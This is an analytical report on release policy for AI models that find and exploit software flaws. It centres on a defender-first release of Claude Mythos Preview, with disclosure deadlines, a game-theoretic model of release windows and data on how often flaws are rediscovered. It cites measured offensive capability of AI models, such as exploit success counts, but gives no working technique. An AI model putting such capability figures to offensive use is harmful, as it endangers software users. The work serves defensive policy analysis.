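# When delaying an offensive capability helps defenders more than attackers

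## What does it mean to delay an offensive capability?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it did not plan to make it generally available because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranked the model above all but the most skilled humans at this, and reported that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven large companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable tool.

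In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, guessed that other companies would release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months. Until then, Anthropic could influence who had such a tool by selling the model to everyone, keeping it in-house, or choosing who got access first.

An offensive capability is any tool, model or piece of knowledge that makes attacks possible or easier. People who find one have to decide whom to tell and when, a choice that is older than AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note that computer security leans towards openness, while cryptography, biosecurity and nuclear security are more secretive, and people in those fields still argue over the rules. All of these fields face the question of when a delay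 helps defenders more than attackers.

Attackers and defenders are both varied groups. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated "hacktivists", thrill seekers and insiders. A state's hackers may be able to build an equivalent of a withheld tool, while a thrill seeker mostly uses what is already public, so the same delay can hold back the thrill seeker and barely affect the state. A defender is anyone who prevents or limits the harm, whether or not they are the target. For example, a hospital may be the target of an attack while the firms that write and update its software do most of the defending.

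Most of these capabilities are dual-use, serving both attack and defence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic never trained the model specifically to hack. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The balance between attack and defence can still vary between models. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. That jump in offensive ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding the model back, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

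### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working means of using it, and a patch is the repair. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of how laboratories release AI models, treats each vulnerability as a race between two pipelines of unequal length.

Attacker and defender both have to find the flaw. The attacker then has to build an exploit and strike, while the defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Testing takes time because a patch that breaks a payroll system or a ventilator would be disastrous, whereas an exploit only has to work. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, points out that users are safe only after they download and install the update.

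Releasing a patch also gives attackers a second way to find the flaw, because they can study the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on users' machines. This gap can be long. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*).

Suppose an attacker and a software maker find the same flaw on day 0. The attacker needs five days to build an exploit. The maker needs ten days to write a patch and ten to test it, so the patch ships on day 20, and the last user installs it on day 50. At least some users are exposed for 45 days, from day 5 to day 50, and all users are exposed for the first 15 of those days.

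If the maker instead finds the flaw 60 days before the attacker does, the last machine is patched ten days before the attacker starts. Those 60 days are a head start, the time between defenders being able to act on a capability and attackers obtaining it. With a head start of 30 days, the attacker is ready on day 35 and the slowest users are exposed for 15 days, or longer if the attacker learns enough from the patch released on day 20 to be ready sooner.

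### Disclosure and zero-days

Security researchers have arranged such head starts for years through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, describes the aim as reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired.

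Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* is a well-known example. A product's maker gets 90 days to patch a flaw, and Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch is released, so that users have time to install it. If the maker releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If the maker misses the deadline and any short grace period, Project Zero publishes them without a patch, which puts users at risk but gives makers a reason to hurry. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days, because withholding the details doesn't protect anyone from attackers who already know them.

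Most people use "zero-day" to mean a flaw of that last sort, but definitions vary. Anthropic applies the word to any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was public. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings for "zero day vulnerability", three for "zero day exploit" and three for "zero day attack". The narrower sense is more useful for questions about delay, so here a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before its public disclosure or repair. No attacker was known to have exploited most of the thousands of "zero-days" that Anthropic announced in April, so they were less alarming than zero-days in this sense.

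Landolt and colleagues set out three assumptions on which coordinated disclosure rests: attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before somebody else rediscovers it, and working backwards from the patch to an exploit takes longer than updating most machines. They argue that AI now weakens all three, so the laboratory that releases a flaw-finding model, rather than the finder of a single flaw, now makes the decision that sets the defender's head start.

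Delaying an AI capability is different from delaying the disclosure of a software flaw. A patch permanently fixes a flaw on every machine that installs it, but it doesn't remove the ability to find flaws, which will still be useful against next year's software. OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It was an early staged release, in which a developer makes a model available in steps, by size, function or group of users. Shevlane and Dafoe later warned, in 2020, against applying the lessons of software disclosure directly to AI. They observed that software flaws tend to have quick, complete and easily distributed fixes, while other dangers may have none.

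### Closed and open-weight models

A laboratory's control over access to a model depends on who has its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send in requests, so the developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and cut off access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards, for instance by training it further.

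Staged release of a closed model delays wider access to a capability only until an open-weight model matches it. After that, the developer's list of approved users does little to limit who has the capability. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### Three kinds of delay

"Delaying" a capability can mean three things, which differ in who holds the capability. The table shows who holds it in each case, assuming nobody steals it or builds an equivalent.

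| | The developer | Selected defenders | Everyone else, including attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release (no delay) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defender-first release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embargo | Yes | No | No |
| Slowing development | No | No | No |

An embargo withholds the capability from everyone outside the developer, including defenders. (In coordinated disclosure, "embargo" means keeping a vulnerability secret before publication while the software's maker knows about it, which is closer to what this report calls a defender-first release.) *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on access to AI hacking tools, warns that denying such tools to all defenders can create an "offensive overhang," in which attackers get similar abilities from open models, by theft or through their own work, and use them against defenders who have never handled such tools.

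Defender-first release gives the capability to selected defenders while attackers and the public still lack it. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the broader strategy "differential access" and argues that some defenders should have access even to the most dangerous systems. Unlike an embargo, defender-first release creates a capability gap, a difference between what the two sides' tools can do at a given moment. Landolt and colleagues note that general release gives both sides the newest model and an embargo leaves both with the previous one, while only defender-first release puts them a generation apart. While the public had no access to Mythos Preview, for example, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

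Slowing development means that the capability comes into existence later. Until then, attackers cannot steal it, but defenders cannot study it either and must prepare for a tool whose strengths they can only guess at. Slowing development also requires more than one laboratory to take part. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control obstructs good uses along with harmful ones.

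Actual decisions mix these kinds of delay. Anthropic's choice in April was a defender-first release for about fifty organisations and, in effect, an embargo for every other defender. A small software firm outside the programme could benefit from patches made by the programme's partners, but it could not run the model on its own code.

### The argument and its conditions

The case for delay, and the main doubt about it, fit into a short argument:

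1. The capability will reach attackers sooner or later, whatever its first developer does.
2. Until then, time passes for attackers as well as for defenders.
3. A delay improves the defenders' position only if they gain more from that time than attackers do.
4. So a delay helps defenders when, and only when, they make better use of it.

The argument relies heavily on its first premise. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* defends it by distinguishing the frontier of AI from any fixed level of ability. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, but once someone has reached a given level, reaching it again rapidly gets cheaper. Toner expects that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping that level of ability from attackers permanently would therefore mean policing smaller and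 smaller machines owned by more and more people. Toner proposes treating the interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what is coming and can prepare, partly through measures unrelated to AI, such as plans for recovering from a large attack. Anyone who thinks permanent restriction is workable will reject the premise, and Toner names Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as the clearest advocates of such restriction. They aim to keep the capability from attackers permanently, so how defenders use the delay matters less to them.

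In the invented example, a 90-day embargo on the tool that finds the flaw would make both sides start on day 90 and leave the exposure at 45 days, as before. If defenders use the embargo to cut installation from 30 days to ten, exposure drops to 25 days. If only the attackers prepare, and cut their building time from five days to one, the delay does harm by raising exposure to 49 days.

Postponement has some value by itself, because it prevents attacks that would have happened in those 90 days, and for a grave enough danger that may be reason enough to delay. But defenders also go without the tool for those 90 days, and defending is no easier afterward. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, by fixing flaws before software ships. They worry about the transition, when the advantage goes to whichever side gets the most out of the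 tools and careless releases could make that the attackers. A delay is meant to help defenders get through that period.

Whether delay helps defenders more than attackers depends on much the same factors that Shevlane and Dafoe listed for publishing research, including whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. For delay, these factors reduce to four conditions. First, attackers must not steal, buy or independently rediscover the capability before defenders have used their time. Second, the defenders who need to act together must be able to do so easily enough to finish before the delay ends. Third, attackers must not use the same months to prepare equally well for getting the capability. Fourth, defenders must be able to build a defence and install it on the systems at risk in the time they have.

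## When does extra time favour the defender in theory?

Suppose that a large body of software contains 1,000 flaws, and that attackers will get a powerful new flaw-finding tool when a delay ends. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each week, defenders find and fix 5% of the flaws that remain. That leaves 540 flaws after 12 weeks and 292 after 24, so the longer delay leaves the new tool much less to find. If there are N flaws at the start and defenders fix a share d of the remainder each week, the number left after t weeks is

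R(t) = N(1 − d)^t

By this measure a longer delay is always better. But attackers can search during the delay too, with the tools they already have. Suppose that each week they find 5% of the flaws they don't yet know about, independently of the defenders, and save them for later. Their usable stock consists of the flaws that they have found and defenders have not fixed. If a is the share that attackers find each week, this stock is

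A(t) = N(1 − d)^t × [1 − (1 − a)^t]

The part before the multiplication sign is the number of unfixed flaws, and the part in square brackets is the chance that attackers have found any given one. The attackers' stock starts at zero, reaches about 248 after 12 weeks, peaks at 250 between weeks 13 and 14, when defenders have fixed half of the flaws, and falls to about 207 after 24 weeks. So attackers have more unfixed flaws to use after a 12-week delay than after a 24-week one.

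The size of the peak depends on how fast each side works relative to the other. Attackers who find only 1% a week never hold more than about 66 usable flaws. If defenders double their rate to 10% while attackers stay at 5%, the attackers hold about 130 after 12 weeks and 56 after 24. If both sides double their rates, the peak is still 250 but comes earlier, around week seven.

A fix also protects only the systems that install it. If a share c of systems installs each fix, the remaining exposure is

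E(t) = N[1 − c + c(1 − d)^t]

When c is one half, exposure is equivalent to 770 flaws open on every system after 12 weeks and 646 after 24 weeks. The attackers' stock of flaws, weighted the same way, now keeps growing because half of the systems stay open to every flaw attackers find.

| | Start | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws left, if every system installs each fix | 1,000 | 540 | 292 |
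| Attackers' usable stock | 0 | 248 | 207 |
| Equivalent flaws left, if half install | 1,000 | 770 | 646 |
| Attackers' equivalent stock, if half install | 0 | 354 | 457 |

Defenders write the same fixes whether all systems install them or only half do. But if only half do, the second 12 weeks of delay leave attackers with about 100 more flaws they can use on the day the delay ends.

### When a change helps both sides equally

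Doubling both rates in the example changed the timing of the peak but not its height. In 2002, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson reached a similar but more general result in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. At the time, supporters of open-source software argued that publishing a program's code helps defenders find flaws, while makers of proprietary software said it helps attackers. Anderson showed that, under fairly standard assumptions, publishing the code helps both equally.

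The argument uses a model from the study of software reliability. Testers tend to find the most conspicuous flaws first, so the remaining ones get harder and harder to find. In a large system, after t hours of testing, the chance that the next hour exposes a flaw is roughly

K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for about 10,000 hours between failures.

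The formula comes from adding up the contributions of many flaws with very different failure rates. Suppose a flaw causes failures at a rate ε per hour. The chance that it remains undetected after t hours of testing is e^(−εt), so it contributes ε × e^(−εt) to the current failure rate. If flaws become rarer at higher rates, in proportion to 1/ε, then the ε cancels and the total is the integral of K × e^(−εt) over all rates, which is K/t.

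If every flaw becomes λ times harder to find for attackers alone, their chance of success per hour falls from K/t to K/(λt). But if testers were slowed too, their t hours achieved only what t/λ hours would have otherwise, and the attackers' chance is K/(λ × t/λ), which is still K/t. For example, suppose flaws become five times harder for everyone to find and testers put in 10,000 hours. They achieve what 2,000 hours would have achieved before, so an attacker working at the old speed would find one of the remaining flaws about once in 2,000 hours. Because the attacker is also five times slower, the first success still takes about 10,000 hours.

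Withholding a flaw-finding tool from everyone also makes flaws harder for both attackers and defenders to find. So in Anderson's ideal case, neither an embargo on the tool nor its general release would affect security in the long run.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* later listed the assumptions behind the result. There must be enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws must be independent, people must find them at random, and makers must fix them as soon as anyone finds them. Anderson compared the result to an economic theorem that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved auction raises the same amount of money. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised very different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it points to the conditions that caused the differences.

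For questions of delay, the model's most important limitation is that K/t describes a long-run equilibrium. A new tool disturbs that equilibrium, and the transition may matter more than the new equilibrium. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used flaws for which a patch already existed, so the assumption of immediate repair was false. According to a study of its mainframe software, IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also had reason to delay updates, which might stop a critical system from working.

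The symmetry also breaks, this time in the attackers' favour, when a system has many flaws that are each very hard to find. If a system has a million flaws, and each would take a billion hours of testing to find, somebody testing at random will find one in about 1,000 hours, and an attacker needs only one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the particular one that the attacker found. Extra time does little for defenders of such a system unless they also get much better at searching.

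Flaws that resemble each other can favour either side. Anderson gives the example of stack overflows, a common type of memory error. Attackers benefited at first because they could test many programs for the same mistake, but defenders later built tools that blocked the whole class. The security processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had the opposite history. Few outsiders examined them for about 20 years, so defenders had plenty of time but little reason to use it. After researchers published the first attacks in 2000, others found so many more that the technology became largely ineffective.

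Software makers also keep adding new code, which brings new flaws. If they add 20 flaws a week in the invented example, the total falls only to 724 after 12 weeks and 575 after 24, and never drops below 400. The assumption that defenders remove 5% of the flaws each week may also be too hopeful. Anderson reports that Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, studied databases of known flaws in 2004 and found that discovery was depleting the supply very slowly, if at all. If defenders remove only 0.5% each week, a 24-week delay still leaves 887 of the original 1,000 flaws, even if no new ones are added.

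Rescorla concluded that finding and fixing flaws might do net harm, because the patched software would be barely harder to attack, while anyone who had not installed the patch would become an easy target. The evidence for this comes from flaws that people found before modern AI. A model that finds hundreds of flaws in one browser speeds up repair, but we can't tell from that number how many flaws it missed.

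### Who learns more from disclosure

Anderson's result covers changes that affect both sides in the same way. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) deals with information that one side may need more than the other. It begins with the computer security experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster slogan "loose lips sink ships", which can't both be right everywhere.

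Swire reconciled them by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

It makes sense to keep a minefield's position secret, because revealing it would help the enemy a lot and one's own side very little. When attackers already know the design of an encryption method and thousands of experts want to check it, publishing it makes sense. A powerful flaw-finding model helps both sides a lot, so it belongs with information sharing, where the holder has good reasons both to disclose and to be careful about who receives it.

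Swire's conditions explain why such selective disclosure is easier in some fields than in others. An army can identify its own soldiers and order them to improve their defences. Public disclosure helps defenders more when many outsiders use the system and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them install a fix. A defender-first release resembles the military case in that the developer can check who receives the model, but the developer cannot order a hospital to install the resulting patches.

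Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, at a rate that depends on the attackers. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but less well if trespassers come repeatedly, can learn where the pit is, and can tell each other. Attackers can easily probe mass-market software as often as they like, so hidden defences protect it poorly.

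A defender can restore some of the surprise by changing its defences. Changing passwords does this, and Swire suggested shipping a program in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might fail on another. A delay could help defenders make such changes, which would be useful even if defenders didn't find every flaw before the attackers. But each version might interact differently with other software and introduce new bugs.

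The weak point of the approach is estimating how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that this is harder than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions because they expect attackers to need weeks for something that takes less time. Swire agreed in a reply that it is often hard to estimate. Shostack also pointed out that information moves through a public market, a restricted market of official sharing, and an underground market whose efficiency outsiders can't easily judge. Restricted sharing takes more effort per person reached than publication does. People who release information to defenders first therefore accept slower distribution among defenders in the hope that the underground market is slower still.

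### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor infinite

A deadline can change how fast defenders work, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a coordinator who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker who then decides when to release the patch. In their model, the best policy is a deadline between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, long enough for the maker to produce a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

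Suppose a software maker can produce a patch in 60 days at a cost of 1,000, or in 150 days at a cost of 700. Until the patch arrives, users lose 10 a day while the flaw is secret and 100 a day once it is public. The maker bears a tenth of those losses, for instance through lost business, and chooses the option that costs it less.

| Publication after | Maker patches after | Maker's total cost | Users' losses |
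|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 60 days | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| 60 days | 60 days | 1,060 | 600 |
| Never | 150 days | 850 | 1,500 |

A 60-day deadline before a vulnerability is published gets the maker to produce the fast patch without exposing users while they wait for it. Immediate publication also makes the maker hurry, but users are exposed for the whole 60 days. If the vulnerability is kept secret permanently, daily losses stay low, but the maker can take the cheap, slow option.

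Defenders can waste the extra time they are given. Anderson mentions giving one maker nine months to repair a flaw before publication, and the maker spent all nine arguing internally about which department was to blame. If a developer delays a model without saying when the delay will end, defenders may waste that time too.

Data on real attacks give some support to the idea that publishing a flaw speeds up both attackers and defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully published flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full publication raised the risk of a first attack and spread attacks faster and more widely. In a summary on an LSE blog, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully published flaws also ended sooner. They infer that full publication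 sped up countermeasures too. The comparison suggests that limited disclosure mainly delayed attacks, which helps only if defenders can do something more useful with the extra time than they would have done under pressure.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, added an attacker who decides whether searching for new flaws is worth the effort. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching is easy. An attacker who can search easily will attack anyway, so silence protects users very little, but one who finds searching hard may rely on published flaws. Landolt and colleagues consider the case where AI has made searching that easy, and defenders' only remaining head start is a better model.

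### A game with a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues turn that idea into a game with three players. The laboratory moves first by committing to a window W, the number of weekly rounds for which it withholds a new model from the attacker. The defender and the attacker then compete over a small set of flaws for 48 rounds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the leader chooses while anticipating how the others will respond.

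For each flaw, the attacker is in one of three states: flaw not found, flaw found, or working exploit built. The defender is in one of five: flaw not found, flaw found, patch built, patch tested, or patch shipped. In each round, each player takes one action on one flaw or does nothing. An action either moves the player to the next state or fails and changes nothing. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can also try to reverse-engineer an exploit from it, even without having found the flaw.

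The chance of success depends on which AI model the player has. Five rates describe each model, one per type of action (shipping a tested patch always succeeds):

| Chance of success per round | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work back from a patch to an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

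Attacks cause damage only after the attacker has a working exploit. From then on the attacker can strike every week, and each strike causes damage of

d × (1 − coverage)

where d is the damage when no system has the patch, set to 1. Coverage is the share of systems that have installed it. It is zero until the patch ships and then rises by a fixed share ρ of all systems each week. Landolt and colleagues set ρ at about 0.11, so that coverage is complete after nine weeks, which matches an industry average of 63 days to remedy a flaw.

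Suppose the attacker has an exploit in week 7 and the defender ships a patch in week 10. The attacker does full damage in weeks 7 through 10, then less each week as users install the patch, for a total of 8. If the attacker is ready only in week 12, the total is about 3.1. Because users install the patch slowly, a defender who ships first still suffers some damage.

A general release has a window of 0 rounds, and a defender-first release has a window of 1 to 48 rounds. An embargo keeps both sides on the previous model for all 48 rounds.

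Landolt and colleagues solve the contest backwards, finding the best moves in the final round, then the best moves in the round before, given what will follow, and so on to the start. The attacker's gain from damage equals the defender's loss, so the contest has a single value for each window. The defender's welfare is this value, which is negative, minus 0.05 for each action. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus another 0.05 for each week in which it withholds the model from the attacker. The laboratory tries every window and picks the one with the highest payoff.

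### Better tools for both sides

In the first set of results, the attacker and the defender always have the same model. As that model improves from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but defender welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

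They attribute this to the attacker's shorter pipeline. A better model doesn't speed up defenders' installation, so an attacker who is ready earlier has longer to do damage. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue similarly, though without a formal model, that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than a comprehensive defence.

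The success rates allow a rough check. An action that succeeds with probability κ takes 1/κ rounds on average, so adding up the rounds for each step gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw. The defender's figures include one week for shipping, and the attacker's leave out the option of working back from a patch.

| Model that both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
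|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With the two oldest models, the defender is faster on average despite having more steps, so a shorter pipeline is not enough to put the attacker ahead. The attacker takes a narrow lead with Opus 4.5 and a three-week lead with Mythos Preview. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of building an exploit rises more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch roughly triple. If future models improved more at patching than at exploitation, giving both sides the same model could start to favour defenders.

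In the sensitivity tests, patch-testing and patch-writing had the greatest influence on attack success and on the defender's welfare, while a faster way of deriving exploits from patches had the least. At its peak, that route still accounts for 21% of the attacker's exploits with one flaw and 54% with two. It disappears when users install patches fast enough to cover every system in a little over two weeks.

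### The effect of a head start

A defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch after 10.2 weeks on average, while an attacker with Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks to build an exploit, so the attacker's three-week lead becomes a 1.5-week lead for the defender. In the game with two flaws, keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 raises the defender's welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26.

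The laboratory does best by maintaining this gap for 24 of the 48 weeks. Compared with general release, this lowers the attack frequency to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, about nine-tenths of the gain from keeping the attacker on the older model throughout. Maintaining the gap for the other 24 weeks would add only about 0.27 to welfare and cost the laboratory 1.2. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks.

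The success rates are uncertain, so Landolt and colleagues drew them at random from the range of estimates, 150 times for each step from one model to the next, and solved the one-flaw version of the game again for each draw. Defender-first release won in 80% to 95% of the draws.

| New model (replacing the one before it) | Share of draws won by defender-first release | Median window in weeks | Average reduction in attack frequency |
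|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87% | 25 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 | 23% |

The case for waiting is weakest for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the defender gained nothing from waiting in at least a tenth of the draws. A laboratory that held back every minor update would be delaying releases over very small differences in capability.

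### How much weight the game can bear

The success rates in the game are estimates by a language model, GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues had it play a panel of five experts, among them a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each expert benchmark results and other evidence and asked for the chance that an action would succeed. If GPT-5.1 overrates patch-testing, the whole panel probably does, and the spread of its answers will not reveal the error. The random draws take their range from that spread and leave the installation rate and the rules of the game fixed. The figure of 80% to 95% therefore measures how well the result holds up under disagreement within the panel, not the probability that defender-first release is the right policy.

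The 168-day figure is less certain than the finding that defenders should get a head start. The best length for the window depends on the cost of delay, for which Landolt and colleagues had no public data. They chose a cost of 0.05, from the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. For Mythos Preview, defender-first release performed better at every cost they examined, but the best length changed. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked the conversion from rounds to calendar time against an actual rollout. The cost of delay falls on the laboratory, so a laboratory in a hurry to sell its model may choose a shorter window than would be best for everyone else.

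The game can also include three flaws at most, because the calculations grow so quickly, while Anthropic reported thousands. Going from one flaw to two doubles the best window, but there is no reason to expect the doubling to continue as more flaws are added. The game's defender works on one flaw a week, whereas real defenders can work on many at once, though they may run short of people to test the patches. Because the game has only one defender, it also can't show what happens to firms that the laboratory leaves out.

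Landolt and colleagues also assume that the defender can see the attacker's progress perfectly. A real defender rarely knows which flaws an attacker has found, and will spend some of the head start on the wrong ones. They argue that this assumption overstates how well the defender does under every policy but doesn't change how the policies rank, which is plausible but untested. They also assume that the attacker cares only about damage and ignores costs, which biases the results against the defender.

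A more serious omission is the possibility that attackers get the new model early. In the game, a 24-week window always lasts 24 weeks, because nobody steals the model or builds an equivalent. Suppose instead that attackers have a 5% chance of obtaining it each week (again an invented figure). A planned 12-week window then gives defenders an average head start of 9.2 weeks, and a 24-week window gives them 14.2. Doubling the planned delay therefore adds five weeks of protection instead of 12, and the laboratory may withhold the model for the full period without knowing that attackers already have it or an equivalent. The game cannot show how long the actual head start of 2026 lasted, which has to be established from evidence.

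The game is also of little use for judging embargoes, because its assumptions give an embargo almost no chance of winning. It assumes that defenders under an embargo keep the old model, install patches at the old rate and make no other preparations, while the laboratory pays the full cost of 48 weeks of delay. If defenders instead used the time to cut installation from nine weeks to three, the damage from an exploit ready in week 7 would fall from 8 to 5, given a patch shipped in week 10.

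## How long can a capability be kept from attackers?

A developer decides when to release a capability, but not when attackers get it. Someone else may discover it independently, someone trusted with it may leak it, or a rival may build an equivalent. One of the best-kept secrets in cryptography lasted about 16 years, while details that Microsoft shared with security firms in 2025 may have reached attackers within two weeks.

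### A secret that lasted 16 years

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher, a method of scrambling messages with a secret key. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 the designers knew a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the scrambled versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses statistical patterns in the results to work out the key.

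IBM built DES to resist this attack. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, also knew of the attack, and IBM kept it secret after talks with the agency. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the attack, which worked on many other ciphers, and so would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

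Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method in 1990. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Several other ciphers were much weaker against it, including Japan's FEAL, whose designers had not known to guard against it.

DES had two advantages that software rarely has. Its defence was in place before anyone used the cipher, so nobody had to install a patch, and few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, so rediscovery was slow. The 16 years measure only the time until public rediscovery. Soviet codebreakers, for example, could have found the method earlier and would have had no reason to announce it. Keeping the method secret also didn't protect DES against other attacks. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in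 less than three days by trying one key after another.

### How often people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured how often software flaws are rediscovered and got very different rates. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in products such as the Firefox and Chrome browsers and the Android phone system, and found that two or more people independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

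Much of the difference comes from what each team could observe. Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws that people had reported to software makers, often for a reward. Many of those people search the same popular products with similar tools, and a second report of the same flaw goes on record. RAND's flaws were probably harder to find, because they came from skilled specialists who had turned them into working exploits and kept quiet. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence service found one of the flaws and said nothing, RAND counted the flaw as still secret, so the 5.7% is closer to a minimum.

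At RAND's rate, outsiders would find about 2.4% of a stock of flaws during a five-month delay, and at the higher rates they would find 6.5% to 9%. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview by September 2026. If all of them had stayed unfixed for five months, outsiders would have found between 240 and 890 at these rates. An attacker often needs only one flaw, and with just 100 unfixed flaws and RAND's low rate, outsiders would still have about a 91% chance of finding at least one in five months, if the discoveries are independent.

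When flaws are rediscovered often, attackers sooner find what defenders already know, but each repair is also more useful. At RAND's rate of about 5.7% a year, fixing 1,000 secret flaws removes about 57 that outsiders would have found within a year. At a rate of 20%, it removes 200.

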